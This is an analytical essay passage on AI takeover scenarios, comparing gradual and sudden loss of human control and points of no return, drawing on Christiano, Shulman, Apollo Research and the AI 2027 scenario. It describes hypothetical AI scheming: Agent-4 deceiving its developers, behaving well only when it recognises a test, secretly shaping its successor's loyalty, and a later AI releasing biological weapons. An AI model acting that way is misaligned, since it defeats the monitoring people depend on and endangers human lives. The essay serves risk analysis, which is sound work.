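This argument is serious because it rests on few assumptions. The systems don't have to scheme, agree on a plan or win a war. Each person who hands a job to a machine may benefit, and nobody has to make an obvious mistake. A commenter who defended the idea online argued that, unlike in Christiano's scenario of influence-seeking systems, training doesn't have to produce anything that seeks influence, because companies, bureaucracies and states already do.

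Thomas Larsen, an AI forecaster, thinks the term lumps together several different dangers. He argues that if AI systems really serve their owners, they will compete on the owners' behalf and then hand over whatever is left, so anyone who predicts disaster has to explain what happened to that surplus. For instance, wars might use it all up, the systems might not have been serving people after all, or fierce competition might do something irreversible early on, such as boiling the oceans.

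The same commenter replied that people who reason like this forget that an organisation made of humans isn't a human. An AI system could serve a company perfectly while the company had no use for most people. That's a good answer, but the company still has shareholders, who may be able to vote and pay taxes. So how badly this ends depends a lot on who owns the machines and whether everyone else can still make the owners share. Slow change at least gives people time to fight about that, if they notice early enough that they need to.

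Gradual harm can also have a sudden ending. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks from AI, such as a superintelligence seizing power, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken a society over time. In her accumulative scenario, the weakened society eventually collapses from a shock that a healthier one would have survived. People would probably date the catastrophe to the shock, even though most of the damage came earlier.

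### How long could half-lost control last?

Shulman doubted that the world could stay partly out of control for long. In his 2019 exchange with Christiano, he argued that people with fairly well-behaved AI would immediately use it to build better-behaved AI, and would undo most of the earlier damage, such as websites that manipulate people into clicking. But if people had already lost the power to undo the damage, he expected them to keep losing control until they had almost none.

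Christiano largely agreed. He said that robots would take over soon after the gradual loss he had described, perhaps within about a year, depending mostly on how early things went wrong. He called Part I misleading on this point. He had meant it to describe the last period when people could still have changed the outcome, but that period might be very short for an onlooker. He wrote that if there is a Dyson sphere (a vast array of machines collecting a star's energy) in 2050, it's not clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048 and 2049.

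On this view, Part I counts as a sudden ending. Clarke and Martin read the essay itself differently. They thought the systems in Part I never take over openly, and that there might be an even chance the systems leave some humans alone, though those humans would have little power.

An example shows what would have to be true for the year to be right. Suppose that if people have more than half of the control in the world, they can use it to win back the rest, and if they have less than half, they keep losing it. Their distance from the halfway point doubles every three months. Starting with 49% of the control, they would lose all of it in about 17 months, the same time they would need to win everything back from 51%. Starting with 45%, they would lose it all in ten months. But if the distance doubled only every ten years, people who started with 49% would still have some control after half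 a century.

Shulman's argument is about the direction of change. The expectation that the change will be fast rests on Christiano's belief that dangerous AI will arrive shortly before the "singularity", when technology would be advancing far faster than today. Someone who expects robots and factories to take decades to spread could accept everything Shulman said about instability and still expect a half-controlled world to last the rest of their life. Shulman allowed for one such world, in which some countries are taken over by their AI systems and others aren't.

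The hopeful half of Shulman's argument is weaker. Companies with manipulative websites could make them less manipulative without advanced AI, but they have little reason to, and a better-behaved AI wouldn't give them one. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about incentives, people could have perfectly obedient AI and still drift toward a bad outcome, because each of them would use it to compete. Shulman's argument works best when a government or a large majority wants the damage undone and has the power to enforce that.

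### The day it becomes too late

If the last real chance to act comes before the robots do, the date of the takeover is a poor guide to when people should act. Kokotajlo gives three examples of a point of no return that nobody would see on the news:

- A superhuman AI is still locked in a laboratory, but nobody knows how to align it and other developers will soon release their own. There isn't time to persuade them not to.
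- Fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and are improving faster than safety methods. Too many people are making money from them for a slowdown to be politically possible.
- AI isn't capable of much except persuasion, but it is so good at that that politics has become hopelessly tribal, and no government or AI company will take the risk seriously.

The AI in the last example doesn't want anything and isn't capable of taking over even a village. The disaster might be years away and might involve a system that nobody has designed yet.

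One critic objected that no single day is the point of no return. The critic argued that people are always losing some of their influence over the future, and had already lost some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection, so a point of no return only roughly approximates this long decline. Kokotajlo had mentioned that influence might disappear over several years and that the decline might already have begun, but the critic thought this should have been the main picture rather than an afterthought.

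The approximation is more useful when the decline is steep. Suppose the chance of preventing a catastrophe stays near 60% for years and then drops to 5% in six months. It makes sense to call those months the point of no return and to do everything possible before they begin. If the chance instead falls steadily from 60% to 5% over 20 years, it drops by 2.75 percentage points each year. No single year is then a natural deadline, and people who wait for one will miss many opportunities to act.

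The point of no return also comes at different times in different stories. Clarke and Martin reasoned that it comes earliest with influence-seeking systems, whose goals don't depend on what people think and which only have to be able to stop humans from taking back control. The companies of the production web would come next, since they can start using up essential resources as soon as nobody can stop them. Systems that aim for good reports have to wait until they can control what people see. The systems in Part I have to satisfy so many measures that the world must go on looking good for a long time. If this ordering is right, the influence-seeking systems, whose revolt would be the most obvious, also leave people the least time to prevent it.

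Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, describe a similar gap between danger and disaster. They say society enters a "state of vulnerability" once an AI system has, or could get by itself, enough ability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control. After that, a trigger would be enough to bring one about. Humans might create this state by putting AI in charge of something critical because it's cheaper or because a rival has done so. An AI system might also create it by getting around its restrictions.

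The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. For example, when users asked older GPT models about a certain rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. Nobody had intended or predicted this. It was funny in a chatbot, but a similar fault in a system that ran a country's air defences could start a war.

Stix and colleagues conclude too quickly that a vulnerable society would almost certainly lose control of AI in the end, and that "every deployment is a roll of the dice". If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster in 50 years is about 39%, and it keeps rising towards certainty. But if better testing and monitoring halve that risk each year, the chance that a disaster ever happens is only about 2%, so society could stay vulnerable for centuries and probably be fine. They do recommend using strict monitoring and emergency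 plans to try to prevent a loss of control, but they don't think anyone could be sure of succeeding.

A society can reach the point of no return before or after it becomes vulnerable. In the earlier example of the revolt, the point of no return came a year before the systems were strong enough to win, because replacing them took a year. A society that could replace its systems in a week could be vulnerable and still have time to withdraw their permissions.

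Official definitions of loss of control differ on which of these moments counts. Stix and colleagues quote the Singapore Consensus, an international statement on AI safety research, which requires "no clear path to regaining control". That dates the loss to the point of no return. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also covers a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". The agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably meet the bill's definition, although OpenAI could still switch them off.

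Stix and colleagues leave out gradual disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain to classify. Their categories range from minor deviations, through great but containable damage, to permanent outcomes such as human extinction. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a world where people are alive and comfortable but powerless, which doesn't fit well anywhere on that scale.

### Two dates in one story

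AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Larsen and three others published in 2025, gives dates for both moments. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and has two endings. In the "race" ending, the United States keeps developing AI because it fears losing to China. The dates are invented, so they can't show that anything similar will happen, but they make the gap between the two moments easy to see.

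In March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that can do the work of its best programmer. By August its AI can match the best researchers, and by December it is far better than any human at every mental task. It isn't obvious whether this nine-month path is gradual. Each system is only somewhat better than the one before, but in September OpenBrain makes a normal year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

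A system called Agent-4 also arrives that month, with about 300,000 copies running, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. Agent-4 has learned to value success at its tasks and the growth of its knowledge and influence, and it has no real concern for people. It knows that OpenBrain wants something different, but it doesn't try to escape, because if it seems trustworthy, it will get to design its successor, Agent-5. OpenBrain wants Agent-5 to follow the company's rules, but Agent-4 secretly plans to make it loyal to Agent-4.

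People could still stop Agent-4 at this stage. The government and OpenBrain have agreed on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. Researchers have tools that detect when Agent-4 is thinking about deception or taking over the world. The alarms keep going off, but some are false, and Agent-4 behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Outside the company, the most visible effects of AI are lost jobs and a booming stock market.

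The point of no return in the race ending probably falls between September, when Agent-4 is planning its successor, and December, when OpenBrain has a superintelligence. After that, even a researcher who found proof of the plot would have to outwit a much smarter AI that was helping to run the investigation.

The visible disaster comes at least two and a half years after the probable point of no return. *My response to AI 2027* (2025), by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes the end of the story. An AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides that the remaining humans are in the way and releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities.

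Here are the dates from three of the stories, with the point of no return inferred from what people could still have done:

| Story | Point of no return | What everyone would notice | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented revolt | Year 4.7 | The revolt, at year 6 | 1.3 years |
| The "race" ending | Late 2027 | Biological attack, mid-2030 | About 2.5 years |
| The flash economy | Second year at the latest | No single event | Unclear |

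Buterin doubts that the attack would work. The story gives the AI powers far beyond today's, and he thinks people would have them too. If so, a society with much better defences against disease might survive 2030, and late 2027 would not have been the point of no return. Any such date depends on a guess about what defenders could still do afterwards. Buterin's objection is weaker if the defenders' own AI systems are loyal to Consensus-1, because then people wouldn't really have those powers.

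*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* explains that when the AI Futures Project published its *AI 2027* scenario, 2027 was the team's single most likely year for superhuman AI, rather than its median estimate. The team expects many of the events to unfold in much the same way if they happen in 2030 or 2035, because they depend more on how fast the takeoff is than on when it begins.

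### Path, ending or neither?

What people mean by "gradual" affects what they do about it. There are three ways to answer the question, and each suggests a different plan:

| What "gradual" and "sudden" describe | When to act | Whom to watch |
|---|---|---|
| The path | As problems appear | Developers who might leap ahead |
| Only the ending | Before people become unable to recover | Whoever runs systems that people can't replace |
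| Nothing precise, so drop the words | Before the next important milestone | Whoever is closest to reaching it |

Most people who say "gradual" mean the path, and the path matters. Clarke and Martin pointed out that in the story of one project leaping ahead, humans make only one or two crucial decisions, to build the system and perhaps to release it. In most of the gradual stories, they must also automate much of the economy and then respond badly to trouble for years. These stories need a reason people keep going, usually strong economic or military competition. So a gradual path gives people more chances to avoid disaster, including after any warning shots.

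A gradual path makes takeover easier in one respect. After people have spent ten years putting AI systems in charge of factories and drones, those systems already have most of what they need to take over, whereas a system that leaps ahead starts with almost nothing and needs extraordinary abilities to beat everyone else. A plan to deal with problems as they appear could therefore work well for nine years and fail in the tenth, when the systems that control the response revolt.

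Suppose instead that only the ending matters. People in the race ending would then have to act by the autumn of 2027, whatever the stock market was doing, and would ask how long it takes to replace each important system rather than how well the latest model scores on tests. This is better advice for someone worried about a sudden revolt, but it ignores how the path changes people's defences. Defenders may have AI of their own if AI rises slowly in many countries at once, as Buterin argues, but they probably wouldn't after a sudden jump by one project.

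It also gives little help if control is lost without a distinct event. Nobody in the production web is plotting, so a regulator that watched the most suspicious company would learn very little. Critch compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If you distract one of them, the others keep walking and the straggler soon catches up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to keep one person away. For AI, he suggests easing competition as well as making each system safer. That would mean watching entire industries, starting long before anyone could identify a victim.

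Larsen would rather drop terms like "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff". He finds them unclear, and he thinks Christiano's test based on world output is arbitrary. He also objects that people attach other beliefs to the terms. When they hear "slow", they assume that the public will have recognized the danger, or that alignment will be easier. He prefers to say when a milestone will arrive, or how far apart two milestones will be. His examples of milestones are automating coding, all AI research and roughly the whole economy, and increasing the Earth's energy output a thousandfold.

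A commenter agreed that the names are bad but defended the idea behind them. The commenter argued that whether progress is smooth or sharp has been one of the main disagreements in AI safety for about ten years, and that people who compare only dates may never find out why they disagree. That seems right. Two forecasters could both put automated research in 2029, one because she expects steady progress and the other because he expects a breakthrough that year. If little had changed by the end of 2028, only she would have good reason to revise her forecast.

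A more basic problem with Larsen's list is that all four milestones are about what machines can do, not whether people could still manage without them. Ajeya Cotra's idea of "self-sufficient AI" comes closer to addressing this. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she defines it as AI systems with enough factories, mines and robots to keep growing their own population without human work. If every human died in a plague, the AI systems could still repair their power plants and dig up quartz for new chips.

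A prediction of when AI will become self-sufficient is more useful alongside a prediction of when people will come to depend on AI, since either could happen first. If no large country could run its power grid without AI by 2031, and AI became self-sufficient in 2036, people would have five years to settle who was in charge while the systems still depended on them. The order could also be reversed, with self-sufficiency in 2031 and human dependence in 2036. AI ability could rise equally smoothly in both cases, and "gradual takeoff" would describe either.

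"Gradual" and "sudden" are still clear words if the speaker says what each one describes, as in "AI improved gradually and people lost control suddenly". "People lost control in 2027 and found out in 2030" is also clear, and the gap between those dates affects which defenses to fund. In the race ending, a better way to check Agent-4's thoughts in the summer of 2027 might have saved everyone. Masks and vaccines would have helped in 2030 only if Buterin is right that it wasn't yet too late.
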